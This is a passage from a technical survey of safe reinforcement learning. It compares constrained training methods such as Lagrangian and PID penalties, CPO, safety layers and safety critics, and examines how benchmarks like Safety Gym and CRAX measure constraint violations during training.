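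A seven-joint arm has at least 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, but CoLSafe doesn't have to explore them. It adjusts only three settings of the controller that handles the joints. This is a sensible way to make a large system tractable, although it limits the arm to behaviours that those three settings can produce. CoLSafe still needs a finite list of settings and a known $L$. It is also more conservative than SafeOpt and ended with a smaller certified set, because its average over neighbours has an error that more data cannot remove. With the published settings, the interval always extends at least 0.875 to each side.

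Murali and colleagues extend this estimator to agents that move. When the agent takes a measurement, the algorithm updates running totals only for nearby cells, so the time per update does not grow with the amount of data. On a 40-by-40 map of Mars, exploration took 0.79 seconds and broke no constraint, while an earlier method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and broke one. They also report 1,979 certified states, against 674 for the earlier method. Something must be wrong with the 1,979 count, since the map has only 1,600 cells and a sixth of them are unsafe.

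The update time grows with the number of variables, but not with the number of measurements. In tests by Murali and colleagues, the estimator averages over two neighbouring cells in each direction. On a two-dimensional grid, 13 cells lie within that distance of a measurement, including the measured cell. On a twelve-dimensional grid, 9,993 do, and the algorithm would have to store running totals for every cell. Murali and colleagues leave higher dimensions to future work.

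## How neural-network agents are trained under constraints

A neural-network policy needs no grid over the state space. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated humanoid robot with 102 state variables. A grid with ten cells per variable would have $10^{102}$ entries. The policy network has about 9,000 parameters, which the training algorithm updates after each batch of episodes.

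The main methods differ in how they bring safety into these updates, and also in the step at which violations get in.

### A penalty that rises only after the cost

The most common approach is the Lagrangian method, which turns the constrained MDP into a problem without a constraint:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \geq 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Here $d$ is again the cost limit, and $\lambda$ is a penalty weight. If a policy's cost is above the limit, raising $\lambda$ lowers the expression without bound, so the policy cannot be the solution. If the cost is below the limit, the minimum over $\lambda$ is at $\lambda = 0$, and only the reward counts.

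In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It improves the policy on reward minus weighted cost, then adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + K_I\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

The second step allows violations because the weight rises only after the measured cost exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, $K_I$ is 0.01, and a weight of 2 would hold the cost at the limit. If the weight starts at 0 and the policy's cost is 75 per episode, each update adds 0.5, so the agent runs four batches of episodes far above the limit before the weight reaches 2. The policy then takes several more updates to respond, and the weight keeps rising while the cost is above 25. By the time the cost falls to 25, the weight is too high, so the cost keeps falling and the agent gives up reward unnecessarily. Then the weight shrinks and the cost climbs back over the limit.

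Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that control engineers know this behaviour well. The weight is a running sum of past errors, which engineers call integral control, and such controllers tend to overshoot. A simplified version of their analysis makes the reason clear. Let $x$ be the excess cost $J_c - d$, and suppose it falls at a rate proportional to how far the weight exceeds the right value $\lambda^*$:

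$$\dot x = -b\,(\lambda - \lambda^*), \qquad \dot\lambda = K_I\,x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ddot x = -b K_I\,x$$

This is the equation of a frictionless pendulum making small swings, so the cost oscillates around the limit forever. Real training usually has some damping, but Stooke and colleagues still saw the cost oscillate, or overshoot and settle slowly, in most of the environments they tried in Safety Gym, a benchmark suite by Ray and colleagues.

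A larger $K_I$ makes the swings shorter and smaller. In tests on the four-legged Doggo robot, however, a very large value made the penalty jump between extremes, and the robot earned less reward. The convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods instead require the penalty weight to change more slowly than the policy, so, as Stooke and colleagues note, many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

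The right penalty weight can also change during training. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe strip. The Lagrangian agent stayed roughly within the limit for about 350 updates. Then it learned to run, and its constraint violations increased faster than the weight could be adjusted. Starting with a weight of 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

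The method has a further problem if the limit is zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) observe in *SB-TRPO* that, because the measured cost is never negative, the weight can then never decrease, even if it starts too high.

Stooke and colleagues replace the running sum with a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

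Here $\Delta$ is the current cost minus the limit, $I$ is the running sum of $\Delta$ (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. In the pendulum equation, the proportional term adds $-bK_P\,\dot x$, which acts like friction. The derivative term can act before the agent reaches the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost rises from 10 to 20. The ordinary weight stays at zero. With $K_P = 0.05$ and $K_D = 0.1$, the new weight is $0.05 \times (-5) + 0.1 \times 10 = 0.75$, so the agent is penalized while its cost is still within the limit.

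On a task where Doggo had to press buttons, the proportional term damped the oscillations at four different cost limits, and the derivative term removed the overshoot. PID's advantage may depend on the task, since *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian training on its own tasks, even after much tuning. A PID controller also works from costs the agent has already incurred, so if a single update raises the cost from 0 to 60, the controller can respond only afterward.

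### Constrained Policy Optimization and its bound

Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, tries to predict the cost of a new policy before running it. The prediction uses the cost advantage $A_c^\pi(s,a)$, the extra future cost to expect from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ instead of following policy $\pi$ there. The difference in cost between a new policy $\pi'$ and the old one is exactly

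$$J_c(\pi') - J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi',\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A_c^\pi(s,a)\big]$$

The average is over the states that the new policy visits, and nobody knows these before running it. CPO uses the states in the old policy's data instead, and keeps the new policy similar enough for this to be a good approximation. At update $k$ it solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\, a \sim \pi}\big[A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\, a \sim \pi}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \leq d, \quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \leq \delta$$

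$\bar D_{KL}$ is the average KL divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in the states visited. The policies within $\delta$ of the current one form the trust region. (Here $\delta$ is the size of this region, not a failure probability.)

Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is at most

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \leq d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

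where $\epsilon$ is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where it is largest. The second term covers the error from using the old policy's states. This error is at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities, and the trust region limits that difference to $\sqrt{\delta/2}$.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the allowed excess is

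$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02} \times 0.99}{0.01^2}\,\epsilon \approx 1{,}400\,\epsilon$$

If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. For a limit of 10, the bound is therefore below this maximum only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.064. If, in even one state, the new policy's actions add one unsafe step on average, $\epsilon$ is about 1 and the bound is 1,410. Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.995$ in their experiments, which gives an allowed excess of about $5{,}600\,\epsilon$ and a maximum cost of 200.

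A smaller trust region would tighten the bound, but for $\epsilon = 1$, keeping the excess to at most 1 would require a $\delta$ of about $5 \times 10^{-9}$, two million times smaller than the one Achiam and colleagues used. This overstates the problem somewhat, because $\epsilon$ also tends to shrink as the new policy gets closer to the old one. The researchers also derive an update that provably stays within the limit by penalizing every change in the policy. They chose the trust region because that update would take steps that are too small in practice.

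The implementation adds several further sources of error:

- **Estimated advantages.** A neural network predicts future costs from the agent's own data. On the more complex robots, Achiam and colleagues found that one setting of this estimator greatly overestimated how strongly the cost responds to the parameters, and the algorithm then took unsafe steps.
- **Linearized constraints.** The algorithm treats the cost as a linear function of the policy's parameters, which is accurate only for small steps.
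- **Finite samples.** A batch for the humanoid had 50,000 steps, or 50 full-length episodes. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 10, the batch average is typically off by about 1.4, when the limit is 10.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) shortens a step if the new policy fails the constraint, but it checks this with the same samples and approximate prediction it used to choose the step. If the current policy is too far over the limit for any step in the trust region to fix, CPO ignores the reward and only reduces the cost. Achiam and colleagues also build in a safety margin by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state in the next 5 or 20 steps.

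In their experiments, CPO held the cost close to the limit on all the robots, and the Lagrangian agent did so less reliably. CPO's errors were therefore far smaller than the bound allows, so the bound doesn't explain why the method works. Ray and colleagues later found that CPO did worse than Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym. Achiam (2021) says in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the benchmark revealed CPO's limits and prompted the work on PID control. Others still build on the trust-region step, as in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

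### A safety layer that corrects each action

Lagrangian methods and CPO limit an average over episodes. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, want every step to be safe, so they check each action before the agent takes it. Their safety layer assumes that the agent can observe the quantity that has to stay within a limit, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall. A small network learns how the action changes this quantity $\bar c$ in one step:

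$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

The network outputs the vector $g(s)$. If the predicted value exceeds the limit $C$, the layer replaces the proposed action $a$ with the nearest one that meets the limit:

$$a^* = a - \max\left(0,\; \frac{\bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right) g(s)$$

Suppose a data centre is at 24 degrees and its limit is 25. The action sets the computing load and fan speed, in that order, and $g = (2, -1)$. The agent proposes $(1, 0.5)$, which would bring the temperature to $24 + 2 - 0.5 = 25.5$. The fraction is $0.5/5 = 0.1$, so the layer changes the action to $(0.8, 0.6)$, slightly reducing the load and increasing the fan speed. The predicted temperature is then exactly 25.

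The formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time. It also accounts for only the next step, which is a problem for anything with momentum. In one test, a spaceship flew along a corridor of width 1, and the layer began correcting its actions within 0.05 of the walls. If the engines can slow the ship by 1 unit of speed per unit of time, a ship that approaches the wall faster than about 0.32 cannot stop within that margin. The margin therefore has to be wide enough for the speeds the agent will reach.

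The network needs data before training begins. Dalal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, and each episode ended at a time limit or when the agent broke a constraint. The data therefore include the kind of violations the layer is meant to prevent. They argue that a real plant could collect such data safely by setting a cautious limit and switching to a conservative controller whenever the system reaches it. This requires a fallback controller that works.

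After this preparation, agents with the safety layer had no violations in the evaluation episodes run throughout training, on four tasks with ten random seeds each, while agents trained with a penalty near the walls had many. When Dalal and colleagues repeated one random action throughout each episode instead of choosing a new one at every step, the network's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well. They conclude that the training data have to be exploratory.

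### Safety critics and recovery policies

Some dangers develop over many steps, so a one-step prediction misses them. A safety critic is a network $Q_c(s,a)$ that estimates the probability of eventual failure after action $a$ in state $s$. It resembles the reset estimate of Eysenbach and colleagues, but predicts failure instead of return.

An ordinary critic may be badly wrong about actions it has rarely seen. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore train theirs to overestimate the danger. To the usual prediction error they add the term

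$$\alpha\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

Minimizing this term lowers the estimate for recorded actions and raises it for actions that the current policy would choose. An action that the policy favours but has rarely tried is therefore treated as dangerous until data lower its estimate. The wide intervals of a Gaussian process far from any measurement have a similar effect, but their width follows from stated assumptions about the function, whereas the designer picks the strength $\alpha$ here.

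Before each step, the agent samples an action from its policy and accepts it if the critic's estimate is below a threshold. Otherwise it samples again, up to 100 times, and if no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold depends on the allowed failure probability $\chi$ and the failure rate in the previous round of training:

$$(1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \text{previous failure rate})$$

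With $\gamma = 0.99$, an allowed probability of 3 percent and a previous failure rate of 1 percent, an action passes only if its estimated risk is at most 0.0002.

This method needs no data before training, only a signal that a failure has happened. The critic has to learn from the agent's own failures, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that avoiding all failures is impossible under these conditions. Even with $\chi = 0$, the agent still failed quite a few times early on, when the critic was inaccurate. After about 500 episodes, the average number of failures per episode had dropped below the chosen threshold. Across five simulated tasks, the method reduced the failure rate by up to half compared with earlier methods. One of the robots, a walking quadruped, started from a controller that could already stand, so it had some prior knowledge.

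They also prove an upper bound on the failure probability of each new policy. It contains the same trust-region term as CPO's bound, minus a term proportional to $\Delta$, the critic's average overestimate of danger. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the trust-region term is again $1{,}400\,\epsilon$, but the bounded quantity is now a probability, which cannot exceed 1. The subtracted term is $100\,\Delta$, so $\Delta$ would have to be about 14 times $\epsilon$ to cancel the trust-region term.

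Other methods prepare the critic in advance. According to Bharadhwaj and colleagues, the SQRL algorithm has a pre-training phase in which the agent deliberately explores both safe and unsafe states. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2021) learns its critic before training from recorded data that include violations. Its task policy pursues only the reward, and a separate recovery policy takes over when the critic rates the proposed action as too risky. This division resembles that of Eysenbach and colleagues, except that the recovery policy only has to get the agent away from danger, not back to its starting state. The recorded violations still have to come from a source such as a simulator, past accidents or staged failures that do no lasting harm.

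### Why the failures come first

All of these agents except those with a safety layer are model-free, meaning that they learn from rewards and costs without a model of the system. Like the agent of Eysenbach and colleagues, they can learn to avoid a hazard only after encountering it or something similar, usually more than once. Dalal and colleagues note that the agent has to violate a constraint often enough for the bad outcome to propagate back through its value estimates. If a robot drives off a cliff, the estimate for its last action changes first. The estimate for a wrong turn ten steps earlier may not reflect the danger until after later updates.

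Rare failures are especially hard to learn from. If a policy fails once in 1,000 episodes, a batch of 50 episodes contains no failure 95 percent of the time, and the update is then based on an estimated failure rate of zero. When a failure does occur, the estimate is at least 2 percent, twenty times the true rate, and the update overcorrects. Wagner and colleagues attribute the violations that remain across all the methods they tested partly to such sparse costs and to noisy estimates from small samples.

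A second cause is that all states share the neural network's parameters. Consider a policy with a single parameter $\theta$ that picks a random speed with mean $\theta x$ and standard deviation 1, where $x$ is a sensor reading. The reading is nearly always 1, but in one step out of 1,000 it is 5, and any speed above 5 then causes a crash. An update raises $\theta$ from 0.5 to 0.6 because slightly faster driving earned more reward.

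| Sensor reading | Average speed before | Average speed after | KL divergence | Chance of a speed above 5, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (almost always) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.005 | Almost zero |
| 5 (one step in 1,000) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.125 | 0.6% and 2.3% |

The chance of a crash in the rare state has almost quadrupled, although the batch may not have contained that state. A trust region of 0.01 doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the average divergence over the visited states, which is about 0.005 here. The $\epsilon$ in CPO's bound is a maximum over all states, including those missing from the batch. This mismatch is part of the reason the bound has to be so loose.

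### What two recent methods gain, and from what knowledge

The SB-TRPO algorithm of Wagner and colleagues is meant for tasks where no violation is acceptable. When the cost limit is zero, CPO spends much of its training on steps that reduce cost and ignore reward, which can leave the agent safe but unable to do its task. Suppose a robot has useful work to do in a room that contains a hazard. At first it sometimes touches the hazard, so the fastest way to reduce its cost may be to stop entering the room. It would then never learn to work there safely.

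SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction $\beta$ of the cost reduction possible within the trust region, which leaves room to increase reward. If the current cost is 20 and the best policy within reach has a cost of 16, then with $\beta = 0.75$ the new policy's cost may be at most 17. Wagner and colleagues prove that with finitely many states and exact calculations, the cost never rises from one update to the next and eventually reaches the lowest possible value. The practical version uses samples to estimate one direction that lowers cost and another that raises reward, then mixes them. In simulation, it combined reward and safety better than ten earlier methods, although a fifth to a third of episodes on the hardest tasks still had a violation.

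The method requires no knowledge of the system. It aims to reduce violations by the final policy rather than during training. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in a simulator or another setting where violations do no damage, and they describe safe exploration as beyond their scope.

Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do aim for safety at every step. They improve a safety layer called ATACOM, which relies on two kinds of prior knowledge. Each constraint is an explicit formula $k(s) \leq 0$, and the dynamics have a known form:

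$$\dot s = f(s) + G(s)\,u$$

Here $u$ is the control input, $f(s)$ describes how the system moves without it, and $G(s)$ describes the input's effect. ATACOM adds a slack variable $\mu$ for each constraint to measure how far the system is from the boundary. It allows only motions that keep $k(s) + \mu = 0$. The slack can change only slowly when it is small, so the agent must slow down near the boundary.

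If a robot directly controls its speed towards a wall, ATACOM with one common choice of settings reduces a requested speed to about 86 percent at a distance of 1 from the wall, to 10 percent at 0.1, and to zero at the wall. The original version also slowed the robot when it tried to move away, so it could linger near the boundary. The new version uses the known formulas to calculate whether an action would bring the system closer to each constraint, and ignores any constraint that the action would move the system away from.

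Magliano and colleagues tested this on two simulated air-hockey robots and a drone, with 15 random seeds per experiment. Violations stayed close to zero throughout training, and the agents learned faster than with the original layer. The air-hockey arm still had small violations, which they attribute to leaving the motor torques and the low-level controller out of the model.

ATACOM avoids the exponential growth of a grid because it evaluates a few formulas at the current state instead of certifying the whole space. An engineer can write such formulas for a robot's joint limits or the edge of a table, but writing one for a hazard that appears only in a camera image is much harder. ATACOM also needs enough independent controls for the constraints active at the same time. A variant learns the constraints from data instead, and in one air-hockey test it was safer without the initial phase of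 unconstrained practice. Even then, violations could occur early in training, before the agent had learned where the constraints were.

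## How often constrained agents break their constraints while learning

A neural-network policy that stays within its cost limit at the end of training may have exceeded it thousands of times earlier in training. Nearly all measurements of this come from simulators, where violations do no damage.

The historical baseline is Safety Gym, the 2019 benchmark suite by Ray and colleagues. It has three robots: Point, which slides on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has three possible tasks: reaching goals, pressing buttons or pushing a box. Each of the nine combinations of robot and task has two difficulty levels with constraints, for a total of 18 environments. The robot has to avoid danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects, and their layout changes in every episode.

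A step costs 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the limit is an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. Point and Car train for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. An agent exactly at the limit from the first episode to the last would therefore make

$$25 \times 10{,}000 = 250{,}000$$

unsafe steps, and by the benchmark's standard it would have satisfied the constraint throughout. Doggo trains for 100 million steps, so its allowance is 2.5 million.

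SafeMDP guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that the agent never takes an unsafe step. A low enough cost limit would ensure the same. For $\delta = 0.05$, the expected number of unsafe steps over all 10,000 episodes must be at most 0.05, which means a limit of 0.000005 per episode, five million times lower than Safety Gym's. The agent's data could not show whether it met such a limit. Point and Car collect 30 episodes per batch, so an agent exactly at the limit would take an unsafe step about once in 6,700 batches, and the whole run has only 333.

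The comparison is a little unfair to Safety Gym. Many of its hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can drive across, and the figure of 25 was an experimental setting, not an estimate of tolerable harm.

### What the first benchmark found

Ray and colleagues report three numbers for each algorithm: the return of the final policy, how far its cost exceeds the limit, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over the whole training run divided by the number of steps. An agent that stays at the limit throughout has a cost rate of 0.025. To average over environments, they divide each number by the result for PPO, a standard training algorithm that ignores costs. TRPO is a similar algorithm that uses a trust region, and the Lagrangian versions of both add the adjustable penalty. The averages cover all 18 environments, with three random seeds for each:

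| Algorithm | Return | Final violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian agents ended close to the limit and had about a quarter of the unconstrained cost rate, but they earned only a quarter to a third of the unconstrained return. They lost more return where hazards were denser. PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.354 of the unconstrained return on the easier level and 0.126 on the harder one.

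CPO kept most of the return but removed only about 40 percent of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues say approximation errors kept it from fully satisfying the constraint in nearly all of the environments. These failures weaken the case for relying on CPO's good record in the 2017 experiments, where the errors stayed small. They do not refute CPO's theorem, because the theorem's bound is so loose.

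Ray and colleagues may have underestimated CPO, because they left out the learned failure predictor that had given the original version a safety margin, and their code may not have been the best available. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, compared that code with their own implementation on four navigation tasks. CPO's final cost was 2.0 to 3.7 times the limit with the older code and 1.1 to 1.8 times with the newer, so it still broke the limit on all four.

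The averages also hide large differences between the robots:

| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian, return | TRPO-Lagrangian, return | CPO, return | CPO, final violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.348 | 0.565 | 1.005 | 0.353 |
| Car | 0.373 | 0.374 | 0.794 | 0.361 |
| Doggo | 0.0 | 0.054 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

Without constraints, Doggo learned to walk and did its tasks well. With a Lagrangian penalty, it stayed near the limit but achieved almost nothing. With CPO, it was about as unsafe as it was without constraints. No algorithm made Doggo both safe and useful, even with ten times as much training as the other robots.

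Doggo's body is probably only part of the explanation. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian again achieved only 5 percent of the unconstrained return with Doggo when the task was to reach goals among hazards. When the task was to run in a circle without crossing a boundary, the same algorithm achieved 77 percent and kept the cost below half the limit. So a constrained agent can learn to walk safely, but learning to steer around scattered obstacles at the same time seems to be much harder.

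### CRAX: the same question with 50 times as much training

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, moved this kind of benchmark onto graphics processors, which made far longer tests practical. They trained seven constrained algorithms and unconstrained PPO on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, with 500 million steps per run and ten seeds. The cost limit was again 25 per episode.

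For four of the algorithms, on the easiest level, they also measured cumulative violation during training. If $C(t)$ is the cost per episode after $t$ steps, $d$ the limit, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$, then

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(C(t) - d,\; 0\big)\, dt$$

Cumulative violation is the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, and an agent's cost is 75 during the first tenth of training and 20 afterwards. The agent overshoots by 50 for a tenth of the time, which averages 5 over the whole of training, so its cumulative violation is $5/25 = 0.2$.

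P3O, an algorithm that raises its cost penalty whenever the agent breaks the limit, had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle, where a robot has to circle inside a boundary. It also learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, so an engineer who looked only at learning speed might well choose the algorithm with the most violation during training.

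PID control of the penalty reduced violations compared with the ordinary Lagrangian method on every task where either method broke the limit. Their final results were similar, so testing only the finished policies would not have revealed most of this benefit. Together with the earlier experiments of Stooke and colleagues, this is fairly good evidence that the controller works as its inventors intended.

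The most striking results come from a task in which a simulated humanoid has to run without exceeding a speed limit of 1.41 metres per second:

| Algorithm | Over the limit during training? | Final cost | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Yes | 12.0 | 2,443 |
| PPO with PID control | Yes | 14.3 | 2,416 |
| P3O | Yes, on average by more than the full limit | 19.3 | 1,626 |
| FOCOPS | No | 3.1 | 228 |
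| PPO, unconstrained | Not measured | 1,153 | 5,376 |

All four constrained algorithms in the table finished training well within the limit, but three exceeded it earlier in training. The fourth, FOCOPS, is a trust-region method that barely learned to run, so it had little opportunity to go too fast.

As a rough estimate, P3O's 500 million steps would make 250,000 episodes if each ran for its full 2,000 steps. If each step above the speed limit counted as 1 toward the constraint, an average overshoot of more than 25 per episode would mean over 6 million speeding steps beyond the 6 million that the constraint allows.

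No algorithm ever exceeded the limit on two other tasks, but these were a weak test of the algorithms because even unconstrained PPO finished within the limit. All four algorithms noticeably exceeded the limit only on Point Circle and a block-pushing task.

Tomilin and colleagues also tested agents that saw only 64-by-64-pixel camera images. On five of the eight tasks, neither the constrained algorithms nor unconstrained PPO learned anything useful. On the other three, the constrained agents earned less reward than with ordinary sensor readings and stayed within the limit less reliably.

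In CRAX, the 95 percent confidence interval for a final score on a single task extended about 40 percent to either side of the average with three seeds. Safety Gym also used three seeds, so its results for individual environments are quite uncertain, though averaging over 18 environments reduces the uncertainty.

Poor settings may also account for much of the reward that constrained agents lose. On the block-pushing task, PPO-Lagrangian first earned a reward of 25. After Tomilin and colleagues tightened a setting that limits how far one update can change the policy, it earned 81 at nearly the same cost. Unconstrained PPO had earned 65 with the original setting, at nine times the cost limit. Ray and colleagues had warned that they tuned their algorithms by hand and might not have found the best settings.

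### What each measure leaves out

Three hypothetical agents each train for 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Agent A takes 25 isolated unsafe steps in every episode. Agent B also takes 25 per episode, but all in a row. Agent C takes 250 in a row in each of its first 1,000 episodes and none after that.

| Agent | Cost rate | Cumulative violation | Longest unsafe stretch, as a share of the episode | Final cost |
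|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.025 | 0 | 0.1% | 25 |
| B | 0.025 | 0 | 2.5% | 25 |
| C | 0.025 | 0.9 | 25% | 0 |

All three agents make 250,000 unsafe steps, so they have the same cost rate. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate cannot distinguish steady costs from large swings. They prefer it to counting only the excess over the limit because every unsafe step carries some risk, even within the limit. Cumulative violation distinguishes agent C from the others, but it is zero for A and B. In a table of final policies, C would rank as the safest of the three.

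The cost rate and cumulative violation are averages over the whole run, so longer training makes an early burst of violations look smaller. If an agent in CRAX has a cost of 100 during its first 10 million steps and then stays within the limit, its cumulative violation is only 0.06. An entire Safety Gym run for Point or Car is also 10 million steps long.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure of unbroken violations. For each episode $\tau$ in a batch $D$, take the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps $m_\tau$ and divide it by the episode's length $l_\tau$. The measure is the largest such share in each batch, averaged over batches:

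$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}\right]$$

They calculate it separately for each third of training, and their published results average only the worst tenth of the batches. They argue that a long stay in an unsafe region does more harm than a few brief excursions and teaches the agent less about where the boundary is.

In one test, an agent had to get as close as possible to the centre of a forbidden circle within 50 steps. CPO and WCSAC, an algorithm that limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes, both had a cost rate of 0.11. But in the last third of training, CPO's longest unsafe stretches lasted about 10 steps (20 percent of an episode), while WCSAC's lasted about 25 (50 percent). WCSAC's final policy, however, had a cost of almost zero, while CPO's had a cost of 8.3, above the limit of 5.

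The measure favors algorithms that collect fewer episodes per batch, because the largest of several values tends to be higher than a single value. CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC only one, so CPO's lower score in the result above is more convincing, but some of the paper's other comparisons between algorithms are unreliable. An agent can also get a good score by breaking the constraint for only a few steps. TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the forbidden region in about 9 steps, so it had some of the lowest values late in training even though it broke the limit in every episode.

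Episodes that end early can also make an agent look safer than it is. If a hopping robot exceeds its speed limit at every step and falls over after 20 steps, its cost for the episode is 20, which is within a limit of 25. Eckel and colleagues found that TRPO-Lagrangian's cost curve looked better than a competitor's early in training partly because its episodes were much shorter.

An average over episodes can hide occasional severe violations, even when all the episodes have the same length. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), a car trained with PPO-Lagrangian to reach a target had a mean cost of 36.1 per episode. Nearly four fifths of its episodes stayed within the cost limit, but 13 percent had more than four times the permitted cost.

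Many results concern only the finished policy. The main tables of Ji and colleagues give final costs for 40 navigation tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian's policy exceeded the limit on 15 of them and CPO's on 25. They write that every constrained algorithm met the limit on the simpler running tasks, but their tables show exceptions, including a humanoid with a cost of 60 against a limit of 25. They also examined costs during training, and found that PPO-Lagrangian's costs swung further above and below the limit than CPO's, and that PID control made strongly unsafe periods less frequent.

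Researchers have not settled on one measure since then. *SHAPO* (2026) still reports Safety Gym's cost rate. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports how often and by how much the cost exceeds the limit over the full training log, and how often it crosses the limit in either direction. *CSPO* (2026) counts violations only after the first 30 percent of training. That cutoff is reasonable for comparing how steadily algorithms stay within a limit once they have learned to, but it leaves out the period when the agent has the least experience of what is dangerous.

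### The early burst

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, tried to shrink this first burst of violations. They had noticed that agents with a lower cost limit had a smaller burst, perhaps because the policy quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe. Their method, Simmer, therefore starts with a strict limit and gradually relaxes it to the real one. It also gives the agent its remaining cost allowance for the current episode, so an agent that has used most of it can choose a more cautious route.

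On a simulated pendulum, Simmer considerably reduced the number of episodes that broke the constraint. On Safety Gym tasks with the Point and Car robots, Simmer raised the cost limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. The agents earned about as much reward as with PID control alone, and generally had lower costs and a lower cost rate. They needed more training data because they were in effect learning a series of policies, one for each limit.

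The burst of violations shrank but did not disappear. Sootla and colleagues call it an "inevitable reality" of their model-free approach and see no way to remove it without further assumptions about the environment.

Ray and colleagues hoped that off-policy algorithms, which store old experience and can learn from the same accident many times, might help. Their own agents discarded each batch of data after using it, so they had to keep experiencing unsafe events to keep learning from them. The results of Eckel and colleagues do not suggest that reusing old experience is enough. On a Safety-Gymnasium task that rewards a Point robot for circling, an off-policy Lagrangian agent was unsafe on 33 percent of its training steps, compared with 5 percent for CPO. With the hopping robot, the figures were 72 and 12 percent. For on-policy agents, which use only fresh data, the longest unsafe stretches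 mostly came early in training, but some off-policy agents got worse towards the end.

A replay memory also records accidents only after they happen. The method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* instead starts from a cautious policy, and it met its constraint throughout learning.

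## Methods that combine neural networks with guarantees

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, by Wendl, As and colleagues, introduces SOOPER, the algorithm that starts from a cautious policy. It is one of several recent methods that have a safety proof and also run on neural networks. For most of these methods, the proof covers a version that models the system with Gaussian processes, and a second version with neural networks handles the harder tasks.

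### When SOOPER hands over control

SOOPER is designed to keep the expected discounted cost of every episode in a constrained MDP below the limit $d$. It starts with a fallback policy $\hat\pi$, which may have been trained in a simulator or on recorded data. It also learns a model of the dynamics that gives a prediction $\mu_n$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_n$, as in the work of Berkenkamp and colleagues. Any dynamics within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the prediction count as plausible.

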